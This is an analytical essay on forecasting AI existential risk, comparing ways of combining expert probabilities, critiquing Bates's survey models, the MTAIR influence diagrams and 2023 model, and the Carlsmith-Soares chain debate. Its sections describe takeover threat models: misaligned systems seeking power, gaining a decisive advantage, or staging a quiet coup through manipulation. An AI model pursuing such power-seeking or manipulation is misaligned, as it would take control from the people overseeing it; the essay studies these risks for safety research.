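*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, argues for averaging probabilities instead. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50 percent to a different event and 25 percent to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5 percent, so the total is 97.5 percent rather than 100. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anybody asked about the other two. A single careless answer close to zero can also lower the average of log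 odds by any amount, because log odds have no lower limit.

The simple mean can go badly wrong too, as a reader of that post pointed out. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the simple mean is about one in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. The simple mean is right when we think one of several models is correct but don't know which. The geometric mean has a better record when several informed people forecast the same event.

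Bates's runs fit the first description better, because hardly any of them is an actual person's view. The FTX Foundation employee suggested using the geometric mean of odds to combine people's answers on each step, then the simple mean to turn the resulting distribution into a single probability. Combining the answers on each step with the geometric mean of odds and then multiplying the results gave the 18.7 percent figure.

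Another commenter pointed out that the simple mean can be calculated without simulation, because by the formula above it should equal the product of the simple averages for the six steps. Bates calculated that product as 9.74 percent, compared with 9.65 percent from the runs, and attributed the difference to missing answers. Sampling therefore explains none of the fall in the mean. The total drops from 18.7 to 9.7 percent because the second calculation uses simple averages for each step, and from 9.7 to 1.6 percent because Bates then took the geometric mean of odds across the runs.

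The geometric mean of odds raises the total when it is used to average people's estimates for each step, and lowers it when it is used to average the totals of the runs. Most of the step averages are above 50 percent, and in that range the method gives extra weight to people who are nearly certain. The run totals are mostly small, so the smallest ones get extra weight.

### Removing the extreme answers

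The 1.6 percent also depends heavily on a few respondents. One reader noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety had dropped the highest and lowest forecasts for each component of its nuclear risk estimate before combining the rest. The case for doing so seemed stronger here, because a public survey may include people who gave the questions little thought. Sampling also lets a respondent who gives extreme answers on three steps affect far more than 1 in 42 runs, because each of those answers can turn up in a different run.

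Bates removed the lowest tenth of the estimates, and the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7 percent. Low-risk runs were still common, but far fewer runs had an extremely low risk. Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked. The effect depends on answers that differ by a factor of ten or more, and after trimming, only the step on containing a misaligned AI still had differences that large.

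Bates, however, doubted that trimming was justified. A clinical trial can find that a cancer drug works 50 percent better than its rivals without ruling out that it is no better at all. It would be surprising if we knew more about nearly every step towards an AI catastrophe than doctors know about a drug after a trial. This is a good reason to keep the ranges wide, but it doesn't support the 1.6 percent figure, because widening the ranges lowers the median without changing the mean.

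### Whether the spread can guide strategy

Bates mainly replied that the critics were wrong to focus on the mean, because it discards the shape of the distribution, which can matter to a decision even when the mean stays the same.

Bates gave the example of a house buyer who hears that homes in the area have a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the buyer that an electrician called Smith wired some of the houses so badly that their risk is 50 percent, while the others have a risk of 1 percent. If the average is still 10 percent, Smith must have wired a little under a fifth of them. The buyer's overall risk hasn't changed, but the best course of action has. It is now worth finding out who did the wiring, then rewiring the house if it was Smith or cancelling the expensive insurance if it wasn't.

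This is a sound argument for gathering information, and the Analytica modellers make a similar point. They recommend replacing the distribution with its mean when it is time to decide. Until then, the spread indicates how far new evidence might move our beliefs.

The house example works because Smith either did the wiring or didn't, and the buyer can check. It is less clear how we could check which of Bates's runs matches our world. Suppose one respondent is sure that a coin flip in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives. Another thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1 percent risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99 percent risk. Both would write 50 percent on a survey. Only the second has a reason to fund research before choosing a strategy, yet a survey of people like the first would produce the same chart as a survey of people like the second. The chart shows how much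 people disagree with one another, which may be very different from how uncertain each of them is about the world.

The FTX Foundation employee raised another problem, about what our efforts can change. A 10 percent risk might mean a 10 percent chance that disaster is almost certain and a 90 percent chance that we are almost safe. There seems to be little anyone can do in that case, unless our actions affect which world we get. Suppose three quarters of experts say that aligned AGI will be much harder to build, and a quarter say it won't. The difficulty may be a fixed fact about the technology, or it may depend on whether anybody can build AGI or only well-resourced companies with alignment teams, which governments could influence.

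Bates accepted that acting on the distribution would require a different kind of model. It would need to divide the possibilities by facts that somebody could discover and specify which of those facts an intervention could change. The survey answers don't contain that information.

### When survival needs every step

The effect on the median also reverses if the steps lead to survival instead of catastrophe. In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe happens only if all six premises are true. We could instead suppose that survival requires several things to go right. The product of their probabilities is then the chance of survival, so doubt about the steps lowers the median chance of survival and raises the median risk.

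Suppose survival requires two safeguards to both work, and each has a 70 percent chance of working. The chance of survival is 49 percent, so the risk is 51 percent. If each safeguard's chance of working is instead equally likely to be 50 or 90 percent, the four possible risks are 75, 55, 55 and 19 percent, and the median rises to 55 percent. If the two possible values are 40 and 100 percent, the risks are 84, 60, 60 and 0 percent, and the median is 60 percent. The mean risk is 51 percent in all three cases.

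This reversal requires a different claim about the world, that survival depends on every one of several conditions. Rewording the premises is not enough, because a 40 percent chance that alignment is hard is the same as a 60 percent chance that it isn't, and a model that samples either one gives the same results. Soares and others defend the claim about survival, but doubt about the inputs is not evidence for or against it.

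The choice of which steps to model can affect the risk estimate more than anyone's knowledge of those steps. Suppose survey respondents know nothing and answer with random numbers between 10 and 90 percent. The average answer is 50 percent, so multiplying the probabilities of six independent steps gives a mean of about 1.6 percent. The estimated risk of catastrophe is then 1.6 percent if the six steps lead to catastrophe and 98.4 percent if they lead to survival.

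Bates thought that a good model should multiply probabilities where several things must all happen and add them where there are alternative routes. The skew would still affect the median of any part of the model with several steps in a row, but whether it makes the final result look safer or more dangerous depends on whether that part leads to a catastrophe or to a safe outcome.

### When steps share a cause

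All of this assumes the covariance is zero. The Analytica modellers thought this was probably false for several reasons, but their model treats the six inputs as independent.

An example from the comments under Bates's essay shows how much the estimate can depend on how people's answers are combined. Aida gives each of six steps a 10 percent probability, and Bjorn gives each 99 percent. Aida's total is one in a million, and Bjorn's is about 94 percent. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be right should put the risk at 47 percent. Sampling their answers separately for each step produces mostly combinations of answers that neither of them believes, and the mean falls to 2.6 percent. The geometric mean of the odds of their two totals gives 0.4 percent, which Bates thought was a better summary because the simple mean almost ignores how confident Aida is.

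The actual survey shows a milder version of the same pattern. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the products had a simple mean of 17.3 percent, compared with 9.65 percent for the mixed runs. The geometric mean of odds was 2.3 percent, compared with 1.6. Missing answers affect the comparison a little, but most of the gap in the simple means comes from people who answered high or low throughout. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10 percent, and five of those gave two or more. Bates had expected about one person to give two or more if the answers were unrelated.

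Bates estimated that mixing different people's answers might be lowering the result by about half, but did not think this invalidated the result when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten. Whether to keep the correlation between each person's answers depends on its source. Mixing removes a bias if some people are simply pessimistic about every question, but it discards real information if they are pessimistic because they see an underlying fact that makes several steps more likely.

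Suppose, for example, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy in some deep technical sense, and that its difficulty affects the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 in Carlsmith's argument. The other three premises keep his probabilities of 65, 80 and 95 percent, which multiply to 49.4 percent.

| | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Product of the three | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
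| Alignment hard | 60% | 85% | 60% | 30.6% | 15.1% |
| Alignment easy | 20% | 45% | 20% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Average of each column | 40% | 65% | 40% | | 8.0% |

The three premises' average probabilities are exactly Carlsmith's figures. Multiplying them by the other three probabilities gives his 5.1 percent, but averaging the risks in the two worlds gives 8.0 percent. The shared cause raises the risk by more than half without making any premise more likely on average.

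The chain rule is still exact here if each answer is conditional on the earlier premises. If premise 3 is true, the probability that we are in the hard world rises from 50 to 75 percent, so the probability of premise 4 is 75 percent instead of 65. If premise 4 is also true, the probability of the hard world rises to 85 percent, and the probability of premise 5 is 54 percent instead of 40. Multiplying the probabilities of premises 3 to 5 (40, 75 and 54 percent) by the 49.4 percent for the other premises gives 8.0 percent. A respondent who answers 65 and 40 percent for premises 4 and 5 has averaged over the two worlds at their original 50 percent odds instead of updating on the earlier premises.

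So the example doesn't show that Carlsmith should have said 8 percent. He meant his figures for premises 4 and 5 to be conditional, and if he had already allowed for what we would learn from premise 3 being true, 5.1 percent follows correctly from them. The risk of error is greater for someone who samples the six answers separately, because this can remove a dependence between answers that the original forecaster had taken into account.

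Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have long dealt with this problem, which they call state-of-knowledge correlation. If two valves are of the same type, an error in the estimated failure rate of one is also an error in the rate of the other, and a calculation that samples the two rates separately underestimates the mean risk. The remedy is to draw the shared rate once per run and use it for every valve of that type. In the alignment example, each run would first draw a hard or an easy world and then use that row of the table for all three premises.

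Correlation can also lower the risk. If alignment turned out to be obviously hard, companies might become more cautious about deployment, so a high value for premise 3 would go with a low value for premise 4. This negative covariance would mean that multiplying the separate averages overstates the mean risk. In the two-step chain with values of 3 and 33 percent, a perfect positive correlation raises the mean from 3.24 to 5.49 percent, and a perfect negative one lowers it to 0.99 percent. Doubt about the inputs can therefore change the mean risk, but only if the inputs are related to each other.

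## Influence diagrams: the MTAIR project and its 2023 model

An influence diagram is a graph of variables, decisions and outcomes whose arrows show what affects what. It can represent a cause that several steps share. For example, a single box for the difficulty of alignment can feed every later step that depends on it. The MTAIR team drew a diagram like this of the whole debate about AI risk in 2021 and 2022, but published no probability of catastrophe from it. In August 2023, three modellers working under the same project name published a model that does give probabilities, built around Carlsmith's six premises. It treats the six inputs as independent, so it leaves out any causes they share.

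Later writers sometimes confuse the two. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on automating this kind of modelling, dates the diagram containing Carlsmith's premises to 2021 and attributes to him six premises that differ from his. The probabilities it lists for them multiply to 6.4 percent, though it gives the result as 5 percent.

### A map of disagreements

The MTAIR map grew out of a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, not out of Carlsmith's report. The diagram set out the main disagreements about AI risk and the links between them. Shah later gave his own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Seven researchers extended the diagram after a long review of the literature and described the result in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). In their Analytica diagram, blue boxes hold hypotheses and disputed claims, green boxes hold research agendas,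 and red boxes hold catastrophes. An arrow from one box to another means that learning about the first should change our estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second.

The map centres on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. One module covers analogies, such as human evolution, that people use to argue about how hard intelligence is to build. Others cover the routes to HLMI, how fast AI would improve once it arrives, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, and whether various kinds of safety research would help. A position on one dispute affects the others. For example, if HLMI behaves like an agent, it is more likely to modify itself or design successors, which makes very fast progress more likely and leaves people less time to correct mistakes.

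All of this leads to a set of failure modes, which the team explained in *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*. They did not model catastrophe itself, because it could happen in so many ways, and stopped at points from which it would be very likely. The main division is whether one project, or a coalition of projects, gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition. If it does, catastrophe follows when the project's aims are bad enough, either because its AI is misaligned or because the people directing the AI are. If nobody gains such an advantage, people can still lose control in three ways:

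- AI systems throughout the economy pursue poor stand-ins for what people want, until civilisation cannot recover.
- Many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from humans.
- The AI systems do what their owners ask, but competition between the owners destroys most of what people value.

In probability terms, the structure is

P(catastrophe) = P(D) × P(M | D) + P(not D) × P(L | not D)

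where D means that some project gains a decisive advantage, M that the project's aims are catastrophic, and L that humanity loses control in one of the three ways above. Someone who doubts that any AI could overpower the world would lower the first term, but would also give more weight to the second. In Carlsmith's chain, doubt about premise 5 simply lowers the total. The map also includes deliberate misuse, which Carlsmith left out, and it has no 2070 deadline and no trillion-dollar threshold.

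The team could have put numbers on some parts of the map without a survey. To set an upper limit on the advantage a project needs, they imagined one that attacks nobody and outgrows the rest of the world until it accounts for half of global output. Suppose a project starts with 0.1 percent of the world economy and doubles every six months while everyone else stands still. It needs about ten doublings, or five years, so it succeeds peacefully only if its lead over its rivals lasts that long. Manipulation or force could get it there much sooner, and the team pointed out that Napoleon built his Grande Armée during his conquest of Europe, not beforehand.

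The team listed several faults in this part of the map: its logic is too black-and-white, and it leaves out the possibilities of recovering from a temporary loss of control and of aligned and misaligned systems existing at the same time. The workshop on the 2023 model returned to that last gap.

### The numbers nobody collected

The team planned to ask experts for probabilities, then calculate the risk by Monte Carlo sampling. Before that, they wanted to know whether the experts used terms the same way. An expert's date for HLMI is no use if other experts define HLMI differently or reject the concept.

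*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes the MTAIR team's first step, a method called pile sorting that they adapted from anthropology. An expert gets cards with AI safety terms, groups them in whatever way seems useful, adds any missing terms, and explains the choices to an interviewer. The team hoped that comparing the piles would show where experts think about the subject differently, not just where they assign different odds. At the time of writing, they had so far tried the method only among themselves, and they hadn't worked out how to summarise the results except through long discussion.

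The MTAIR team was unsure who should count as an expert. People who work on AI safety know what the disputed terms mean, but general forecasters may be better at estimating probabilities. The team also wanted the model to include what they called meta-uncertainties, which are doubts about the whole exercise, such as whether long-range forecasting works at all and whether they had drawn the right diagram. They acknowledged that the diagram might be more valuable than any numbers added to it.

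*Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study by Lumina, the company that makes Analytica, describes the quantitative work as a second phase. Aryeh Englander, who had worked on the map, carried on the work with Lonnie Chrisman and Max Henrion, Lumina's chief technology officer and chief executive. Englander, Chrisman and Sammy Martin, another member of the original team, then wrote *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), which presents the model. They used Carlsmith's premises, for which a dozen reviewers had already supplied estimates, instead of attaching probabilities to the map's modules.

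### What the 2023 model contains

The model has about 150 objects and runs in a web browser. A user sets six sliders, one for each of Carlsmith's premises, and sees the probability that each premise and all the earlier ones are true. The last figure is the risk of existential catastrophe. The sliders in the article's first example give 0.37 percent, and the modellers remark that many people in AI safety would find this wildly optimistic. The user also picks the time frame, but the calculation doesn't include it, so two people can get the same total for different periods and wrongly think they agree.

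The modellers wanted to help people on opposite sides of the debate find exactly where they differ. As a precedent, they describe a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on one plan, which became state law. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because those organisations were choosing among known options for existing structures, while Carlsmith's reviewers disagree about events that nobody has seen.

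Alongside the six sliders, the article describes the route to catastrophe in seven propositions, which draw on Carlsmith's report and on a later article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours:

| Carlsmith's premise | Propositions in the 2023 article |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1. APS systems are feasible to build. |
| 2 | 2. There are strong incentives to build them. |
| 3 | 3. Building ones that don't seek power in misaligned ways is much harder than building superficially useful ones that do. |
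| 4 | 4. Somebody builds and deploys misaligned ones anyway. |
| 4 | 5. They are capable of causing a large global catastrophe. |
| 5 | 6. The human response is not enough to prevent a complete takeover. |
| 6 | 7. The takeover destroys or severely curtails humanity's potential. |

Separating deployment from damage is an improvement because different people can prevent each of them. A company or regulator can stop a deployment, while limiting the damage afterwards depends more on security and emergency planning. A 90 percent chance that a company deploys a misaligned system and a 72 percent chance of disaster if it does would together give about 65 percent, Carlsmith's figure for premise 4. Many other pairs of probabilities would give the same result but point to different remedies.

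The model, however, has no separate slider for deployment. One number still covers propositions 4 and 5, so the redrawing changes the explanation but not the arithmetic. The new wording also leaves a gap, because proposition 5 requires only that the systems be *capable* of causing a catastrophe, while proposition 6 assumes that they have caused one. Bates's survey loosened premise 4 in much the same way.

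### The middle reviewer and the fitted curve

Users can load the answers of any reviewer, of Carlsmith himself, or of an artificial reviewer who gives the median answer to every question. The article reports a median of 9.15 percent among the reviewers. The nine complete sets of answers have a median total of only 3.5 percent, but the median answers to each premise are 65, 80, 65, 63, 50 and 90 percent, which multiply to 9.6 percent. The 9.15 percent was almost certainly calculated the second way, from a slightly different group of reviewers. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) shows that he added Levinstein's review only in July 2023, weeks before the article appeared.

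The artificial reviewer assigns a higher risk than most of the real ones because nearly every real reviewer doubts some step, but they doubt different steps. The anonymous engineer gave only 10 percent to premise 4, for example, and Aschenbrenner gave 25 percent to premise 1 and 20 percent to premise 5. Taking the median for each question removes each person's strongest objection, so the combined answers match no reviewer's views and give a risk more than twice the median of the reviewers' own totals.

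The modellers then added the disagreement between reviewers. For each premise they fitted a logit-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on the log-odds scale, with its centre at the median answer and the same variance as the reviewers' log-odds. Users can also centre the curves on one person's answers, such as their own, and keep the group's variance. The program draws from the six curves and multiplies the draws. In the article's chart, about half of the resulting distribution lies below 1 percent. As in Bates's model, adding spread pulled the median far below the point estimate.

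The fit works poorly where one reviewer is far from the rest. On premise 3, eight of the nine complete sets have answers between 15 and 80 percent, and Thorstad's answer is 0.1 percent. Including Thorstad raises the standard deviation of the log-odds from about 1.0 to about 2.6. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, this widens it upwards as well as downwards. The curve is centred on 65 percent and gives an answer above 80 percent nearly four times in ten, though none of the nine went higher than 80. When the premises are multiplied together, these high draws can't offset the very low ones.

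The modellers read the resulting chart as the distribution of expert opinion, with a 50 percent chance that an expert puts the risk below 1 percent. But only four of the twelve reviewers' own totals are below 1 percent, and three are above 17 percent, where the chart puts only about a tenth of experts. The mismatch arises partly from the poor fit and partly because the program draws each answer separately, so it rarely produces someone like Kokotajlo or Lifland, who gave high answers throughout. The chart is therefore not a reliable guide to the distribution of expert views, especially at the high end.

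The article gives two thresholds for that top tenth. An early chart shows 10 percent of experts above 17 percent risk and 5 percent above 27 percent. A later chart, which the article describes as the same kind of result, shows 10 percent of experts above 15 percent. The modellers made the early chart with the setting "Median of all reviewers". They don't state the setting for the later one, but they invite readers to try different groups of reviewers, so the two charts may include different people. Chance could also explain the difference. If each chart used a thousand random draws, the share of draws above a given level would typically vary by about one percentage point between runs, which is enough to move the threshold by a point or two. Either way, the difference is much smaller than the error from treating the curve as the reviewers' real opinions.

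### Mixing in the outside view

The modellers also tried to include the outside view, since many people reject long arguments about AI without finding a specific mistake in them. Their article discusses five comparisons:

- **A second species.** Humans supplanted other animals because intelligence gives power, so a more intelligent AI might supplant us. This argument goes back to Alan Turing and has faced decades of scrutiny.
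- **Earlier predictions of doom.** These have often been wrong. One reason may be "sleepwalk bias", the habit of underestimating how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. A warning of what happens without countermeasures is not a forecast that nobody will take any.
- **The most important century.** It would be surprising to live in the period that decides humanity's future. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replies that economic growth is now so fast that it can't continue for more than a few thousand years, so this period is unusual anyway.
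- **The record of futurism.** People who forecast distant events get no feedback to learn from.
- **The record of technology forecasts.** These tend to overrate how much a technology will change. The modellers quote a superforecasting team that expected AI progress to stall this decade, as it had before. By late 2026 no stall had come, so this comparison justifies less of a discount than it did in 2023.

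Only two outside-view numbers enter the calculation. Each is a credence from 0 (the considerations imply no risk) to 1 (they imply certain catastrophe). The diagram also has boxes with dashed arrows, which are reminders of what to consider and do not affect the result. The user then sets the weights. The outside view always has a weight of 1, so a premise-chain weight of 3 makes the chain count three times as much. Other weights divide the chain's share among the reviewers and the user, and the outside view's share between its two numbers.

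The result depends heavily on these choices, even when the six premise probabilities stay the same. The article doesn't give the formula, but its description suggests an ordinary weighted average. If so, Carlsmith's 5 percent with a weight of 3 and an outside credence of 1 percent with a weight of 1 give 4 percent. Someone impressed by the second-species argument might enter an outside credence of 50 percent instead, which would give 16 percent. With equal weights, the two results would be 3 and 27.5 percent.

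A weighted average would be justified if the weights were probabilities. Let r be the probability that the chain describes the world correctly, p the risk if it does, and b the risk if it doesn't. The overall risk is then

r × p + (1 − r) × b

A weight of 3 to 1 corresponds to an r of 75 percent. On this reading, the outside-view credence has to be b, the risk of catastrophe if Carlsmith's argument is wrong. Users instead enter how strongly the outside considerations support catastrophe. The second-species argument is at least some guide to b. The poor record of futurists is a reason to trust the chain less, and so to lower r, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous the world is if the chain fails. A user who enters a low credence because futurists are usually wrong is treating the argument's unreliability as evidence of safety.

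The blend can also count the same consideration twice. Examples are the scepticism that Carlsmith had already built into his six probabilities and the idea that intelligence gives power, which is part of both the second-species argument and the reasoning behind the chain.

The modellers wrote that merging the two kinds of argument in any deep way seems nearly impossible, and offered their method as one attempt. The method turns a user's general scepticism into a number that others can dispute. But the weights come from the user's judgement, so the blended figure is no more authoritative than the user's gut feeling about how much to trust the argument.

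### Proposals for a better chain

The article also suggests a shorter chain that merges premises 1 and 2 into the question of when AGI will arrive, keeps premise 3, and merges premises 4 to 6 into the chance of a takeover given misaligned AGI. With Carlsmith's figures, the three steps have probabilities of 52, 40 and 24.7 percent, and their product is still 5.1 percent. The result would change only if people made new estimates for the broader questions. The modellers expected the shorter version to suit people who see many possible routes to takeover.

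If the merged first question asks when AGI will arrive, it leaves no way to express a view that premise 2 allows for, that the economy will run on capable tools that don't plan. Participants in a workshop on the model similarly said that many sceptics would accept AGI but deny that it will be an APS system. They also warned that most published forecasts concern AGI, sometimes defined by test performance, and cannot simply be used as estimates for premise 1. A commenter disagreed about which term was the problem, and thought that the definition of APS was vague too but at least concerned the abilities that make AI dangerous, whereas no real system will ever exactly match the concept of AGI.

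The workshop presented the model to fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that draws researchers from other sciences into AI safety. A comment under the article describes the workshop. Several participants wanted to split premise 3 into how likely somebody is to build misaligned APS systems and how difficult it is to build aligned ones. Harder alignment would not necessarily make misaligned systems more likely. A careless company might build a dangerous system even if alignment were only moderately difficult, and companies might hold back if alignment were obviously very difficult. Participants added that developers' ability to detect misalignment would affect what they deploy, and the chain has no step for this.

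Premise 3 can also be true in a world where some developers have succeeded in building aligned systems, which could help defend against the others. To answer premise 4, a respondent therefore has to average over very different worlds. Suppose premise 3 is true, and the possibilities are these:

| World | Chance of this world | Chance of major damage |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems help with defence | 30% | 40% |
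| Warning shots bring a strong human response | 30% | 50% |
| Misaligned systems improve too fast for any response | 15% | 95% |
| Progress is slow, but every system is misaligned | 25% | 90% |

The average chance of major damage is 64 percent, close to Carlsmith's figure for premise 4. Learning that major damage has occurred raises the combined chance of the last two worlds from 40 to 58 percent, and the estimate for premise 5 has to reflect that new mixture. Few people could do this in their heads. A diagram with a box for the type of world would do the calculation, but it would require eliciting more numbers.

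Participants also doubted that the chain should include a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage. The threshold suits a violent or sudden takeover, but it fits poorly when a system seems aligned, receives more and more power from its owners and acquires its resources legally, or when it stages a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure. In those cases humanity could lose control before anyone had recorded a trillion dollars of losses, so premise 4 would be false and the outcome would count as safe in the chain. Participants couldn't settle whether spending on defence should count towards the total.

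Everyone in the group found the phrase "advanced capabilities" too vague, and they suggested replacing it with skills that researchers can measure, such as hacking, economic manipulation and propaganda. The order in which an AI gains skills could matter too. An AI that understands its strategic position before it can plan well might try to manipulate people with no more than human skill, get caught, and so provide a useful warning. One with powerful technical skills but little understanding of the world might still cause great harm in a single step, such as by designing and releasing a bioweapon.

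The group recommended weighting the chain and the outside-view numbers equally, which would give the outside view more influence than it has by default in the model. They argued that financial markets weren't behaving as though transformative AI was close, and that the arguments for risk had received little thorough outside scrutiny. But they also thought the chain leans towards optimism, because it makes catastrophe depend on every step. They didn't want to replace it with a model in which survival depends on every step, since that would introduce the opposite bias.

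Their last criticism was that the chain leaves out catastrophes not caused by power-seeking AI, such as rapid technological or social change that nobody intends or can stop. The 2021 map already included several of these outcomes, such as ruinous competition between people whose AI systems all work as intended. Adding them to a numerical model would require probabilities for the map's modules, which the postponed expert interviews were supposed to supply.

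## Models that add time or reverse the argument

Carlsmith's chain leaves out other catastrophes, as workshop participants complained, and also dates. If a pandemic kills everyone or researchers solve alignment in 2045, an AI takeover that would have happened in 2050 doesn't. In 2023 Bates built a version in which the order of events matters and entered it in Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI risk. With inputs from the 2022 survey, an ordinary chain gave a 9.8 percent risk of catastrophe from loss of control, and the version with dates gave 6.7 percent.

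### A race between three outcomes

Bates likened Carlsmith's chain to a hurdles race with a single runner, who destroys humanity by clearing every hurdle, however long it takes. In the new model three runners compete, and only the first to finish counts:

- Loss of control. AI goes through the survey's version of Carlsmith's steps and ends in catastrophe. Bates assumed that somebody invents AGI by 2070, as the contest question did.
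- Alignment. Researchers find a solution so complete that the risk of losing control falls to zero.
- An unrelated catastrophe. This could be an asteroid strike, a pandemic, permanent totalitarian rule, or somebody deliberately using AI to kill or subjugate everyone.

The program runs the race thousands of times. Each step's probability is fixed at the survey's average answer, but the program picks the time between steps at random from the dates respondents gave. Bates fixed the probabilities so that nobody could attribute the result to the sampling method behind the 1.6 percent figure.

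The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the survey asked, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that uses these medians, alignment always comes a few years too late, so timing shouldn't affect the result. But about 20 percent of respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe, as did 65 percent of those who thought alignment possible within a century.

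Because the step probabilities are fixed, the effect of timing is easy to separate:

risk = P(every step happens) × P(loss of control finishes first, if every step happens)

The first factor is 9.8 percent, so the second must be about 68 percent. In roughly a third of the cases that would have ended in loss of control, one of the other two outcomes happens first. Some of those cases are still disasters, because something else ruins humanity. Bates calls the change an approximately 30 percent increase in risk in one sentence, but this is a slip, since the essay's summary and figures both show the risk falling.

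Bates also ran the model with AI invented in 2024 and in 2070. The risk from loss of control is about half as high with the later date, which gives researchers more time to solve alignment. Bates estimated from this that each year of delay raises the chance of a good future by roughly 0.1 percentage points, but doubted that the model could support so precise a figure. Timing also matters less if catastrophe would come soon, because slow processes would have less time to act. Many forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022, so the same survey today would probably give a reduction smaller than a third.

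The size of the reduction also depends on what respondents had in mind. Some who expected people to solve alignment in time may already have lowered their answers on whether a misaligned AI would disempower humanity, so the race counts that expectation twice. If the program draws each date from a different respondent, as the first essay's method did with probabilities, it also ignores how one person's dates are related. Someone who expects fast progress may put both catastrophe and alignment early. Pairing that person's alignment date with a slower forecaster's catastrophe date can put alignment first even when both of them expected catastrophe first.

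Other choices raise the estimated risk. Bates treated respondents who gave no date for solving alignment as believing it impossible, and counted only a perfect solution, though people might accept one that left a small, known risk. In a variant, a run could also end in alignment if a reliable test for misalignment was ready before AI got access to powerful resources. This moved a significant share of runs from loss of control to alignment. Bates guessed that a plausible model of alignment in several stages might halve the risk again, but kept the variant out of the main results for lack of expertise.

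Bates listed several advantages of Carlsmith's chain over the race model. The chain leaves open whether progress on alignment depends on time or on money and expertise, whereas the race model assumes it depends on time. The chain's premises are easy to split into smaller steps, but partial solutions to alignment are awkward to fit into the race model. Neither model accounts for governments speeding up or slowing down safety research, but the omission is safer in the chain because it makes no specific prediction about dates that could be wrong. The chain is also much less complicated. Bates still preferred the race model for the contest because the question contained a deadline, while Carlsmith mainly needed to know whether the risk was big enough to matter.

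### Catastrophe as the default

In all three of Bates's models, AI causes a catastrophe only if several things go wrong, a structure Soares thought was backwards. Carlsmith had also restated his premises positively, asking for the chance of avoiding each problem, but Soares objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that this leaves the structure unchanged.

Soares's alternative multiplies the conditions for survival. To survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares didn't endorse those numbers, but used them to show that a cautious person can arrive at a 77.5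 percent risk this way and a 5 percent risk by multiplying the conditions for disaster.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three conditions. It might survive with less than 20 years' notice, for example, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity survives 30 percent of the time when at least one condition is missing, its total chance of survival rises from 22.5 to about 46 percent. He also argued that some claims really do require many things to be true at once, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, so the structure isn't a free choice. He thought that nearly every story of AI catastrophe involves his premises, apart from a few cases such as developers who botch an easy alignment problem.

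Carlsmith and Soares therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about the cases their chains leave out. Carlsmith thinks humanity is probably safe if one of his premises is false, while Soares thinks humanity is probably doomed if one of the conditions for survival is missing. Estimating the listed probabilities more carefully can't settle this, because neither chain assigns a probability to those cases.

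### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also argued that in any long chain, if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answers drift towards 50 percent and the product towards 1 in 2^*n*. That product is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5 percent is close to the geometric mean of those two figures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had called this the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. His main example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given each a 50 percent chance. Trump had passed four of them by the time Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's method would have given Trump a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74 percent. Yudkowsky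 blamed the same three weaknesses of long arguments that Carlsmith would later list: failing to fully imagine the earlier stages having happened, reluctance to give extreme answers, and overlooking other routes to the same outcome. He added that even people who try to condition on the earlier stages rarely update as far as they would if they had watched the surprising events happen. Reaching about 74 percent in two stages also takes estimates like 90 and 80 percent, which sound overconfident.

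Trump's nomination is a single case, and Yudkowsky chose it after the surprising outcome. His post also criticized a cryonics estimate by Jeff Kaufman. Kaufman, who had made every probability conditional, replied by asking for evidence of the method's track record before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, routinely broke questions into stages.

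Carlsmith's three-premise version is some evidence against the charge in his own case. He adjusted his probabilities for the number of premises, as a consistent forecaster should, instead of giving every premise 50 percent. Their geometric mean is 61 percent across six premises and 36 percent across three. However, he already knew his six-premise answer when he gave the three-premise one. Soares, writing off the cuff, got an overall probability of 69 percent from six premises and 77 percent from three, and thought both were too low.

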